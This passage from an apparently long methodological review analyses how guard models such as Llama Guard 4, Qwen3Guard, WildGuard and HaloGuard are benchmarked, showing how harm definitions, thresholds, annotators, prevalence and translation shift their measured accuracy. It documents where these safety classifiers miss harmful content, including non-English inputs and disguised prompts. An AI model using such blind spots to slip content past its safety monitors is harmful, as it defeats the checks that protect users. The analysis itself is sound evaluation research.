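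*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) avoids some of these problems in comparing classifiers trained on hate speech against different groups. For each group, the researchers drew equal amounts of hate speech from four datasets, repeating examples up to twice where a dataset had too few, so differences between the groups are less likely to come from the datasets. A benchmark of guard models could do the same by taking equal numbers of violent and profane texts from each source.

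In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing safe texts by having language models write texts that broke a particular safety rule, then rewrite them on the same topic to comply with it. Each kind of harm therefore has safe texts for comparison, and a guard that reacts only to the topic will wrongly flag them.

### The policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard found only 24.9% of the unsafe texts, the second-lowest recall of the 14 guards. Harsh and colleagues call this conservative behaviour and speculate that larger models may have stricter thresholds for flagging a text. But according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the user supplies the policy that defines harm, so a narrow or unclear policy could lower recall as much as a weakness in the model could.

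Harsh and colleagues say they gave the model category-specific policies based on NIST, but they don't publish the wording. It is also unclear whether the model checked each text against one category or all eight. If it checked a violent text only against a profanity policy, "safe" could be the right answer. If it received all eight policies in one prompt, the task may have been harder. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes classifying text under several policies at once as challenging, partly because an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy.

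The model did much better in the tests by Suleymanov and colleagues, with 81% accuracy even before their audit. This makes a general inability to recognise harm less likely, but it doesn't prove that the policy was at fault, because the texts were different and accuracy is not the same measure as recall. The 8.6% recall on profanity is especially hard to interpret, because the policy may have exempted ordinary swearing or not mentioned it.

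### Hate speech with different meanings

Hate speech researchers found that shared category names were unreliable well before anyone compared guard models this way. Fortuna and colleagues examined six datasets whose labels included hate speech, toxicity and aggression. They compared the written definitions, mapped the labels onto a standard list, then ran two experiments.

In the first, they turned each message into a list of numbers representing the meanings of its words, then averaged these lists within each category, so categories with similar vocabulary end up close together. Hate speech in the dataset they call Davidson (the same tweets as AHSD) was close to hate speech in Hateval, a dataset about women and immigrants, but further from that in a third dataset, Waseem. Toxicity and aggression were not close to each other, although both are used as general terms for abuse.

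The distances can't show whether the definitions or the texts differ, because vocabulary also depends on the topic. For example, Jin and colleagues note that many of Waseem's "sexist" tweets are about an Australian television show. The written guidelines are better evidence, and Yin and Zubiaga (2021) compare them in their review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. Waseem's guidelines count any tweet with a sexist or racial slur as hate speech, whereas Davidson's annotators had to consider the context, since an offensive word alone did not make a tweet hateful. Hateval covers only hate against women and immigrants. The same tweet could therefore be labelled hate speech in one dataset and not in another, even if every annotator followed their guidelines.

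In the second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues tested Perspective's toxicity classifier on each category separately. For hate speech, its F1 was highest on Davidson, lower on Hateval, and lowest on Toxkaggle, a set of Wikipedia comments from Perspective's own developers. For toxicity, its F1 was also higher on Davidson than on Toxkaggle. They concluded that each dataset has its own version of hate speech.

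The share of harmful examples in each dataset could explain part of this result. About 83% of Davidson's tweets are offensive or hateful, but only 10% of Toxkaggle's comments have any harmful label. For a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that difference alone would lower F1 from 0.88 to 0.71.

### Harms that are rare in the source texts

Later work found losses that depend on which groups appear in the source texts. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on Waseem's tweets to sort hateful posts by the group they attack, then tested it on SBIC, a dataset of posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. The classifier needed no labelled examples. It started from each group's name, collected related keywords from the tweets, and learned from the tweets that best matched them.

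The classifier trained on the Waseem tweets did about as well as a version trained on SBIC's own texts on posts against women and against Black, Jewish and Muslim people, but it failed on posts against Asian and LGBT people. The word "Asian" appears only four times in the Waseem training tweets, always in phrases about Asian women or girls. A hazard on a guard model's list could likewise be almost absent from its training texts.

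Jin and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the texts. They treated each category's keywords as its definition and changed one factor at a time.

| Training texts | Source of the keywords | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Waseem | 69.8% | 58.3 |
| Waseem | SBIC | 75.1% | 57.8 |
| SBIC | SBIC | 81.4% | 76.6 |

The new keywords recovered 5.3 points of accuracy and the new texts recovered 6.3, so the two causes look about equal. But the keywords recovered no macro-F1, while the texts recovered almost 19 points. The results differ because posts against Asian and LGBT people are only 7% of the test set but count for a third of macro-F1, and the classifier had hardly any relevant texts for them. With the datasets reversed, the texts account for more of the loss on both measures.

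This experiment used a list of keywords as a crude substitute for written guidelines, and every post in it was hateful. It therefore can't show how much accuracy a guard model loses when two datasets define harm differently. Jin and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Fortuna's group, with 1,698 classifiers, did find that inconsistent definitions made it harder to generalise to other datasets.

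### The same name with a different threshold

Two datasets can cover the same kinds of harassment but differ on how severe it must be to count. For *K-HATERS* (2023), a Korean dataset, researchers trained classifiers on equal-sized samples from several Korean datasets and tested them on posts labelled with the K-HATERS levels of normal, offensive and hate. One classifier tended to label offensive posts as hate. Another, trained on a dataset called K-MHaS, often labelled offensive posts as normal and missed the mildest hate. The datasets seem to draw the lines between levels in different places, although differences in the texts may also have contributed to the errors.

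A guard model's own categories can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues note that a privacy violation means different things on social media and in a personnel department. Meta's hazard list includes privacy, but Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4% of the Kang team's texts that broke rules drawn from the GDPR, the European data-protection law. Meta defines the hazard as content that contains sensitive personal information about private individuals, which a request for help with unlawful data collection might not include.

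If two datasets set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, the difference can affect the error rate in every category, but a split by category won't show it. In the earlier example, suppose the target dataset has 1,000 unsafe texts, and the guard catches 360 of the 400 violent ones and 180 of the 600 labelled as harassment. Suppose 300 of the harassment texts are mild insults, which the source guidelines count as safe, and the guard flags 30 of them. Without the insults, the guard catches 150 of the remaining 300 harassment texts, and its overall recall rises from 54% (540 of 1,000) to 73% (510 of 700).

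| | All target texts | Without mild insults |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in recall from 88% | 34 points | 15 points |
| Due to mix | 14 | 8 |
| Due to violence | 2 | 3 |
| Due to harassment | 18 | 4 |

The difference in how the two datasets define harassment accounts for 19 of the 34 points lost, but the first column doesn't show this. A researcher who assumed that both datasets defined harassment the same way would attribute the whole loss to harder inputs.

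Annotators can check a shared category by re-labeling a random sample of its target texts under the source guidelines. In this example, 100 harassment texts would be enough to estimate the share of mild insults as 50%, give or take 10 points. The category results help annotators decide which categories to check first. Harassment is the clear first choice here because violence accounts for only 2 points of the loss.

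## What happens when the inputs stay the same and only the definition of harm changes?

A researcher can test directly for a difference in how severe content must be to count as unsafe by changing that threshold and keeping the texts the same. If the researcher scores the same verdicts on those texts against labels made under other guidelines, harder inputs can't cause any change in accuracy. The change is the definition effect, d(2a − 1), plus the effect of any label noise the new labels add.

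Researchers can also keep the labels and move the guard's cutoff for harm, so that it flags more or fewer of the same texts. This needs no new annotation, but it addresses the slightly different question of whether another cutoff would fit the dataset better.

### A word list scored under two definitions

Hate-speech researchers relabelled old data before anyone did so for guard models. In *I Feel Offended, Don’t Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled OLID, a set of tweets originally labelled as offensive or not, for abuse. In OLID, any profanity makes a tweet offensive. Under the new guidelines, a tweet is abusive only if the writer uses hurtful language to insult or offend a person or group. Swearing at nobody in particular doesn't count, nor does quoting someone else's insult without endorsing it.

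The new labels, called AbuseEval, mark 1,651 of the 4,400 offensive training tweets (38%) and 62 of the 240 offensive test tweets (26%) as not abusive. None of the 9,460 tweets originally labelled "not offensive" became abusive. A narrower definition should produce few such changes, but zero suggests that the team reviewed only the offensive tweets.

Caselli and colleagues also tested a classifier that simply flags any tweet containing one of 861 strongly offensive words. The counts below are calculated from its published precision and recall on the test set.

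| | Labels for offensiveness | Labels for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets labelled harmful | 240 | 178 |
| Tweets flagged | 213 | 213 |
| Correct flags | 134 | 92 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 72.2 | 65.7 |

The word list flagged 42 of the 62 disputed tweets, matching the old label, and passed the other 20, matching the new one. Changing the definition therefore lowered its accuracy by (42 − 20)/860, or 2.6 points. Macro-F1 fell by more than twice as much because the label changes all affected the smaller class. Only 7.2% of the test tweets changed label, so no classifier could have lost more than 7.2 points of accuracy.

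### Raising the bar for toxicity

Harsh and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind in their comparison of 14 guard models. A RealToxicityPrompts text normally counts as unsafe if its Perspective score is above 0.5. They moved this threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 and scored the same verdicts against the resulting labels. Qwen Guard in the table is the 4B version of Qwen3Guard. The accuracies at thresholds other than 0.5 are calculated from the published recall, precision and label counts.

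| Toxicity score above which a text is unsafe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled unsafe | 90.6% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen Guard, recall | 71.2% | 75.7% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen Guard, precision | 96.5% | 89.9% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen Guard, accuracy | 72% | 74% | 70% | 59% | 54% |
| WildGuard, accuracy | 62% | 67% | 71% | 66% | 63% |
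| Llama Guard 4, accuracy | 31% | 40% | 59% | 73% | 77% |

Qwen Guard's precision falls by almost 63 points, but much of that drop occurs because fewer of the texts count as harmful. The precision of a guard that flagged texts at random would also fall, from 90.6% to 24.4%.

Raising the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes 23% of the labels. Qwen Guard's accuracy falls by 12 points and WildGuard's by 5, while Llama Guard 4's rises by 14. Fewer texts count as toxic at the higher threshold, which favors the guard that flags the fewest. Qwen Guard flags about 67% of the texts, WildGuard 55% and Llama Guard 4 only 23%.

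Harsh and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the guards is stable across thresholds. That holds for the top of their ranking by recall, but a guard that flags heavily gets high recall under any definition. By F1, Qwen Guard falls from first of the 14 guards at a threshold of 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. They also defend 0.5 as the default because F1 peaks there, but in their own results F1 peaks at 0.4 for each of the five guards with the highest recall.

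Raising the threshold also changes the mix of unsafe texts. The 11,810 texts from the other three datasets are always labeled unsafe, so their share of the unsafe texts grows from 16% at the lowest threshold to 61% at the highest. EthicalEye, the small toxicity classifier, catches only about 31% of these texts, so its overall recall drops slightly, from 53% to 50%, even though its recall on RealToxicityPrompts alone rises from about 58% to 79%. That rise is evidence against what Harsh and colleagues infer from the overall recall, that EthicalEye is largely insensitive to subtle differences in toxicity.

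Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changes two-thirds of all labels. Most pairs of real guidelines would probably disagree on far fewer. The test also changes only the severity threshold, as measured by Perspective, and never adds or removes a type of harm, such as copyright violation.

### Two written policies for the same prompts

Real policies differ in wording and scope as well as severity. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the same prompts under two of them, once with Llama Guard 3's instructions and once with those of Aegis. (The paper's guard model, also called PolyGuard, covers 17 languages and is unrelated to the *POLY-GUARD* benchmark by Kang and colleagues.) The prompts come from XSafety and MultiJail, which test whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Some are innocuous in themselves, so the paper couldn't simply label them all unsafe.

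The table gives F1 on the English prompts.

| Guard | XSafety, Llama Guard policy | XSafety, Aegis policy | MultiJail, Llama Guard policy | MultiJail, Aegis policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.8 | 57.5 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Aegis, defensive version | 66.6 | 69.5 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 72.1 | 74.9 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Google's moderation service | 50.4 | 55.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| Perspective | 27.6 | 33.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

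On XSafety, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis each score about three points higher when the prompts are labeled under their own policy, as we would expect if the definitions mattered. But Google's service, which follows neither policy, gains more than either of them from the switch to Aegis labels. PolyGuard also gains from that switch, although its categories come from Llama Guard 3. On MultiJail, the choice of policy changes none of the 11 guards' scores by more than 0.7 points, perhaps because most of the dataset's prompts are harmful by any standard.

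These effects are much smaller than those in the toxicity test. They may also be underestimates, because GPT-4o made both sets of labels and may have applied much the same definition of harm under either set of instructions. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many labels differed. A gain in precision could also offset a loss in recall, leaving F1 unchanged.

A second table in *PolyGuard* probably contains a misprint that looks like a large effect of changing the definition of harm. DuoGuard, another guard model, scores 89.2 on a related set of English prompts under the Llama Guard policy and 52.8 under the Aegis policy. The figure next to 52.8, for prompts that mix languages, is 89.26, which is exactly DuoGuard's score for English MultiJail prompts under the Aegis policy. Swapping 52.8 and 89.26 would remove the apparent effect.

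### When new annotators matter more than new definitions

Human labels don't depend on one model's judgement, but they vary between annotators. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, hired crowdworkers to relabel texts from existing datasets under five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of the four. They then scored classifiers trained on the original labels against both the original and the new labels.

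A classifier trained to detect hate speech on the Davidson tweets was 82% accurate on other tweets from that dataset under the original labels. Its accuracy fell to 75% under new labels for toxicity and to 64% under new labels for hate speech. The larger drop for hate speech is surprising because those labels used the Davidson dataset's own definition. A classifier trained on Toxkaggle, however, gained 11 points of accuracy when crowdworkers applied that dataset's own definition of toxicity.

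A difference in definitions cannot explain either change. Crowdworkers often disagreed, and their level of agreement varied between batches. Korre and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, stayed below 0.5 even for the two most consistent definitions.

The samples may also be very small. In one place the paper describes 200 texts per definition, which would leave 50 from each dataset and a margin of error of about ±13 points on each accuracy. Elsewhere it describes five rounds of annotation for each definition, which would allow for a larger sample. It also isn't clear whether all five definitions were applied to the same texts. Korre and colleagues conclude that classifiers tend to do better under broad definitions, but their results more strongly support first relabelling a sample under the target's own guidelines.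 Without that step, an 18-point change caused by new annotators could be mistaken for an effect of the new definition.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* keeps the labels fixed and changes which of the guard's outputs count as unsafe. Texts that the model marks "controversial" count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so each test set has two scores. The table shows the 8B model's F1 on prompts.

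| Test set | Unsafe share | Strict | Loose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 68.9 | 82.8 | +13.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 68.8 | 81.3 | +12.5 |
| WildGuardTest | just under half | 88.9 | 85.6 | −3.3 |
| Aegis | 65% | 91.4 | 76.0 | −15.4 |

The model scores 20 points lower on ToxicChat than on WildGuardTest in strict mode, but less than 3 points lower in loose mode. The texts and labels are the same in both modes, so changing the guard's definition of harm is enough to close most of the gap. The same pattern appears in Chinese translation, where switching from strict to loose mode raises the ToxicChat score by 10.7 points and lowers the WildGuardTest score by 3.2. The choice of mode matters much less for responses. The two modes differ by an average of 1.8 points across the seven English response sets, compared with 7.5 across the seven prompt sets.

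The scores also limit what share of the controversial prompts each dataset can label unsafe. When a guard withdraws some of its flags, F1 rises exactly when the share of those flags that were correct is less than half the original F1. On ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, strict F1 is about 69 and rises when the flags on controversial prompts are withdrawn, so fewer than 35% of those prompts can be labelled unsafe. F1 falls on the other two datasets, so more than 45% must be labelled unsafe on Aegis and more than 44% on WildGuardTest.

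The Qwen Team also trained a 4B model without the third label, so that it could only answer "safe" or "unsafe".

| Test set | Two labels only | Third label, strict | Third label, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

The better of the two modes beats the two-label model by about 10 points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and by 5 on Aegis. The team takes this as a sign that inconsistent policies cause mismatches when a guard can give only two answers. However, they didn't compare the third label with a two-label model whose decision threshold is adjusted for each dataset. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the adjustment, and the third label would add little.

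The 8B model's published average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each test set. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, both below the 87.0 of the 7B PolyGuard model, which has only one mode. An operator with a few hundred labelled texts could probably pick the better mode when their scores differ by 12 points or more, so the choice is realistic, but the other guards in the comparison didn't have it.

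### Is "controversial" a definition or a threshold?

The report defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if applications may differ on whether it is harmful. However, the team created the training labels without using a second policy. They split the training data into two halves. On each half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and used both to label the other half. They labeled text "controversial" when the two models gave different answers. They later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labeling errors.

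In theory, doubling the number of safe training examples halves the odds that an ideal classifier gives to "unsafe". A text with odds of 2 to 1 (a probability of 67%) drops to even odds (50%), so flagging at 50% after the change is the same as flagging at 67% before it. In early tests, the team saw that more safe examples made the model more permissive. (The team later writes that the strict model received the extra safe examples. This contradicts the early tests, so the team may have swapped the two models' names.) Two models trained this way behave much like one model with two thresholds, and the controversial texts are those that score between those thresholds.

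The strict and loose results are still relevant to definitions. If two sets of guidelines cover the same harms and differ only in how severe a text must be to count as harmful, moving the threshold has nearly the same effect as changing the guidelines. But moving the threshold can't make up the difference when only one set covers copyright, because the guard would have to pass clear copyright requests and still flag mild cases of other harms.

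The share of unsafe texts in each dataset could also explain part of the pattern. Consider a hypothetical guard that has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% in strict mode, and 80% and 2% in loose mode. These rates are the same on every dataset, as are the definition of harm and the difficulty of the texts. Switching from strict to loose mode would still raise the guard's F1 by 10 points on a dataset with 13% unsafe texts, as in ToxicChat, and lower it by 6 points on one with 65%, as in Aegis.

 

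But prevalence can't fully explain the differences in score. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard scores lower on Aegis (76.0) than on ToxicChat (82.8), although Aegis has a far larger share of unsafe prompts, so the guard's error rates must differ between the two. Either Aegis labels milder texts as unsafe, as the Qwen Team believes, or its unsafe texts are harder to recognise. Annotators could settle this by labelling the controversial prompts from both datasets under one set of guidelines.

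Harsh and colleagues also scored Qwen Guard both ways, counting the texts it rates controversial either as unsafe or as safe. Counting them as unsafe raises recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and lowers precision from 89.1% to 68.8%. Counting them as safe would move the guard from first to tenth place by recall. The published rates imply that the guard rated about 38% of the benchmark's texts controversial, and that the benchmark labels about 53% of those unsafe, almost the same share as in the whole benchmark. F1 differs by 14 points between the two choices, but accuracy differs by less than 3 because the benchmark's labels split the controversial texts almost evenly.

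### Training on the same texts with new labels

The definition of harm can also change in the training labels. Caselli and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the OLID tweets with their original labels and again with the AbuseEval labels, then tested both versions on Hateval, a dataset of hate against women and immigrants. Macro-F1 was 52.8 with the original labels and 59.1 with the new ones. The training tweets were identical, so the 6.3-point gain must come from the labels. For comparison, Yin and Zubiaga cite an experiment in which BERT classifiers lost 2 to 30 points of macro-F1 when trained on one of four datasets and tested on another.

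The new labels may have helped because abuse is closer to hate speech than profanity is. But they also reduced the harmful share of the training data from 33% to 21%, and the Qwen Team's early tests show that reducing this share is enough to make a classifier more permissive. The BERT results fit that explanation too. With the new labels, the classifier caught 51% of the hateful tweets, down from 71%, and correctly passed 67% of the others, up from 40%. The average of the two rates rose by only 3.4 points. Training a third version on the original labels, with the offensive tweets weighted down to 21% of the total, would show how much of the gain came from the new definition.

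## What loss remains on items that both definitions label alike?

A researcher can remove the effect of conflicting definitions by testing the guard model only on agreed items, the texts that have the same label under both sets of guidelines. If the guard is less accurate on the target dataset's agreed items than on the source dataset's, the difference must have another cause.

### Finding the agreed items

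Annotators re-label a random sample of each dataset under the other's guidelines, and the researcher keeps the items whose old and new labels match.

In the 1,000-item example, both definitions give the same label to 860 target items, and the model classifies 690 of those correctly, or 80.2%. The source test set also contains items that the definitions label differently, so it needs the same filter. Suppose the definitions disagree on 88 of 1,000 source items, and the model's verdict matches the source label on 69 of those.

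| | All items, source guidelines | Agreed items |
|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) | 831 of 912 (91.1%) |
| Target texts | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 690 of 860 (80.2%) |
| Loss | 10.0 points | 10.9 points |

The loss on items that both definitions label alike is 10.9 points (margin of error about ±3.2). This is close to the input effect of 10 points under the source guidelines and a little below the input effect of 13 points under the target guidelines.

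The label audit by Suleymanov and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison with real data. Among items whose labels the auditors left unchanged, their published scores show that WildGuard was right on about 89% in the WildGuard sample but only about 75% in ToxicChat. The gap is 13 to 14 points, give or take 6, compared with 21 points on all items under the original labels. However, an unchanged label is weaker evidence than a second label, because the auditors reviewed only CourtGuard's errors. The scoring of refused requests also still counts against WildGuard.

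Requiring two labels to match removes some label noise. If each set of labels is wrong on a random 5% of items, both are wrong on only one item in 400. But one wrong label makes an agreed item look disputed, so almost 10% of the truly agreed items would drop out.

A filter that takes less work keeps only the categories and severities that have the same label under both sets of guidelines. For WildGuardMix and OpenAI Moderation, it would drop requests about copyright and fraud and keep clear threats. Harsh and colleagues filtered HarmBench this way to fit their own list of harms. They kept 103 of its 400 requests after dropping 100 about copyright, 132 about cybercrime and other illegal activity, and 65 about misinformation. A category filter can't find disagreements among texts labeled safe, because those have no category, so annotators still have to check whether any of them are unsafe under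 the other guidelines.

### Why the filter can hide real difficulty

Disputed items are often borderline, and borderline items are often hard to judge under any guidelines, so removing them may remove much of the difficulty the researcher wants to measure.

Suppose a guard model, scored against the source guidelines, is right on 90% of clear texts and 60% of borderline ones in both datasets. Borderline texts make up 100 of every 1,000 in the source and 400 of every 1,000 in the target. This difference lowers accuracy by 9 points, which is the input effect. The table shows what happens when the researcher drops the texts that the two sets of guidelines label differently, if those are half or all of the borderline texts.

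| Texts in the test | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.0% | 78.0% | 9.0 points |
| Half of the borderline texts removed | 88.4% | 82.5% | 5.9 points |
| All borderline texts removed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 points |

The last row would suggest that the target texts are no harder than the source texts, even though they include four times as many borderline cases.

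If three annotators label each text, the researcher can show this by reporting the guard's accuracy separately for texts on which the annotators were unanimous and texts on which they split. In the example, if annotators split on exactly the borderline texts, accuracy would be 90% on unanimous texts and 60% on split texts in both datasets. The whole loss would then come from the larger share of split texts in the target.

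If the filter leaves some borderline texts, the researcher can also give them more weight. When it removes half of them, counting each remaining one twice brings the loss back to 9 points. This works only if the guard is as accurate on borderline texts that the two definitions label differently as on those they label alike.

### Plainly harmful requests

Some benchmarks contain only requests that most guidelines would call harmful, so they can serve, roughly, as a set of items that both definitions label alike, without any new labeling. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for two of them, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. The second is a set of short, direct requests for dangerous help. Because every item is unsafe, recall equals F1/(2 − F1), which the table shows in brackets. NemoGuard is the version of NVIDIA's safety guard before the one that Harsh and colleagues tested.

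| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 99.5 (99%) | 100.0 (100%) |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.5 (99%) | 98.9 (98%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 98.0 (96%) | 97.2 (95%) |
| NemoGuard-8B | 98.5 (97%) | 75.2 (60%) |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 83.7 (72%) | 60.6 (43%) |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 84.4 (73%) | 57.3 (40%) |

Most guards catch nearly all of these requests, so a general inability to recognise harmful requests can't explain Llama Guard 4's F1 of only 51.3 on ToxicChat.

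ShieldGemma-27B is the clearest exception. Its F1 score of 57.3 on HarmBench means it caught only two requests in five. Its short list of harms may partly explain this. Harsh and colleagues count four categories for ShieldGemma, compared with 14 for Llama Guard 4. On the 103 HarmBench requests they kept, ShieldGemma-2B caught 81.6%, about twice the recall of the 27B model in the Qwen Team's test. This difference is consistent with ShieldGemma ignoring copyright and misinformation because its policy doesn't cover them.

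The category list probably explains only part of the loss. ShieldGemma-2B still missed almost a fifth of the filtered requests, while WildGuard found all of them. NemoGuard missed 40% of the HarmBench prompts, although NVIDIA lists 23 categories for the guard's next version. ShieldGemma's threshold may also be too high, since the 9B model did best at around 0.1 in the Southeast Asian tests. The two HarmBench results also come from models of different sizes. Recall by category for the 27B model would show whether its misses fall mainly outside its four categories.

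Qwen Guard's score on StrongREJECT, the other set of harmful requests in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, is harder to explain. Qwen Guard flagged all 103 HarmBench requests but only 54.6% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. WildGuard and four other guards flagged all 154. Different definitions are unlikely to be the cause, because the requests that remained after filtering concern violence, sexual content, hate and harassment, all of which the Qwen Team's policy covers. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen Guard's recall in those categories was at least 78%.

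This could be a large input effect specific to one model, or a fault in the test, such as an error in how the software read the guard's answers. Harsh and colleagues mention "dataset-specific biases" but show none of the missed requests, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

On the same benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard found only a quarter of all the unsafe texts. It found 81% of the HarmBench requests and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, but only 20% of the unsafe texts in RealToxicityPrompts. The policies it received were evidently good enough for plain requests, so its low overall score comes mostly from the toxic web text, where definitions are more open to dispute.

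Neither benchmark contains safe prompts, so a guard could match WildGuard on both while blocking most harmless requests. Both are also extreme cases of the selection problem, because they were built from requests whose harm is obvious. A high score on them is weak evidence of how well a guard would classify disguised or half-serious requests.

Guards may also have been trained on these public prompts. HaloGuard's developers say they used only the published training portions of benchmarks, but few outsiders could check this, and it doesn't cover the underlying language model's earlier training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B did far worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, but the purpose of the new prompts was also better disguised, so exposure isn't the only possible reason.

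### The same prompts in another language

Researchers can test whether harder inputs lower accuracy by translating the prompts, without removing disputed items. If the guard's definition conflicts with the dataset's on some prompts, it conflicts on the same prompts in every language. The conflict lowers the scores on both the original and translated prompts, so most of its effect cancels when researchers compare the two.

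On the Chinese versions of WildGuardTest and ToxicChat, WildGuard lost 5 to 7 points and other guards lost 1 to 25. The table gives F1 scores from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, first in English and then in Chinese.

| Guard | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 81.6 → 60.7 | 75.6 → 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.0 → 65.6 | 51.3 → 47.8 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 54.3 → 50.6 | 72.9 → 67.2 |
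| PolyGuard (7B) | 88.1 → 87.2 | 71.5 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 88.9 → 88.0 | 68.9 → 68.0 |

The last two rows help rule out bad translation as the main cause. If the translations had often lost what made a prompt harmful, every guard should have done worse, but PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, both trained on Chinese examples, lost at most 2 points. Qwen3Guard may have had an advantage because the Qwen Team used its own models to translate both the training data and the test sets, but PolyGuard's training data was translated by other models. NemoGuard's 21-point loss on WildGuardTest is therefore mostly due to the Chinese input itself rather than translation errors.

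Losses on machine-translated text are harder to interpret without such a check. Kumar and colleagues tested 11 guards on OpenAI Moderation in English and in Google Translate versions. F1 fell for every guard on the translations, by between 3 points (Llama Guard 2) and 21 points (DuoGuard). Even the 7B PolyGuard lost 5 points, which could come from the guard itself or from translation errors.

### HaloGuard in Hindi and Thai

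The largest losses come from PolyGuardPrompts, a test set that Kumar and colleagues made by translating WildGuardMix's test prompts and responses into 16 languages and keeping the English labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports these results for the 0.8B model's classification of prompts.

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 |
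| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 |

HaloGuard flags more than two-thirds of the safe prompts in the Indic group, about three times the English rate. However, the Indic group is probably only Hindi, and the Southeast Asian group only Thai, because the table appears to use PolyGuardPrompts, which includes no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages. The developers' text calls the table an internal evaluation, but its averages are identical to the scores they give for PolyGuardPrompts and can be reproduced by counting each of that set's 17 languages once.

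The developers also describe PolyGuardPrompts as partly made of natural conversations in many languages, which would mean that the prompts differ between languages. But Kumar and colleagues used such conversations only for training. The error rates support Kumar and colleagues' account. Together with the F1 scores, they imply that 43% of the prompts are harmful in every language group, as we would expect if the prompts are the same in each language.

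Prevalence is constant, so class balance can't explain the fall in F1. Accuracy falls from about 87% in English to 58% in Hindi. HaloGuard's F1 of 66.2 in Hindi is only slightly better than the 60 a filter would get by flagging every prompt.

Translation errors could explain only a small part of the rise in false alarms. For each language, Kumar and colleagues had three people judge 50 items in English and in translation. Translation quality averaged 81 out of 100, and the majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94). The sample was small, and judging both versions may have encouraged people to give them matching labels. But mistranslation would have to turn nearly half of the safe prompts into harmful ones to account for the whole rise.

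The English baseline is less certain. HaloGuard's F1 on WildGuardTest is 95.9 elsewhere in the report but 87.1 on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts, which should contain the same prompts. The low miss rate of 0.3% suggests that the developers used a lower threshold on PolyGuardPrompts. That would raise false alarms in every language, perhaps most in those where harmless prompts already score close to the cutoff. A higher threshold for Hindi might recover some of the loss, but the developers don't report testing one.

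They blame limited training data, noting that harmful prompts make up only 29% of the Indic training examples and 30% of the Southeast Asian ones, against 45% in English. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. The share is even lower for the European group (27%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), where HaloGuard flags far fewer safe prompts. Fewer harmful examples should also make a guard more permissive, as the Qwen Team's early tests showed.

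An earlier version of HaloGuard learned to associate non-Latin script with harm because its developers had translated only harmful prompts. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Any set of guidelines would label that sentence harmless, so the error came entirely from the input. Adding harmless prompts in each language reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

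### The same meaning in other words

Rewording a text within one language is a smaller change than translating it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on reworded chatbot responses. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for testing hate-speech detection. The same model then rephrased each response several times and discarded versions it judged to have a different meaning.

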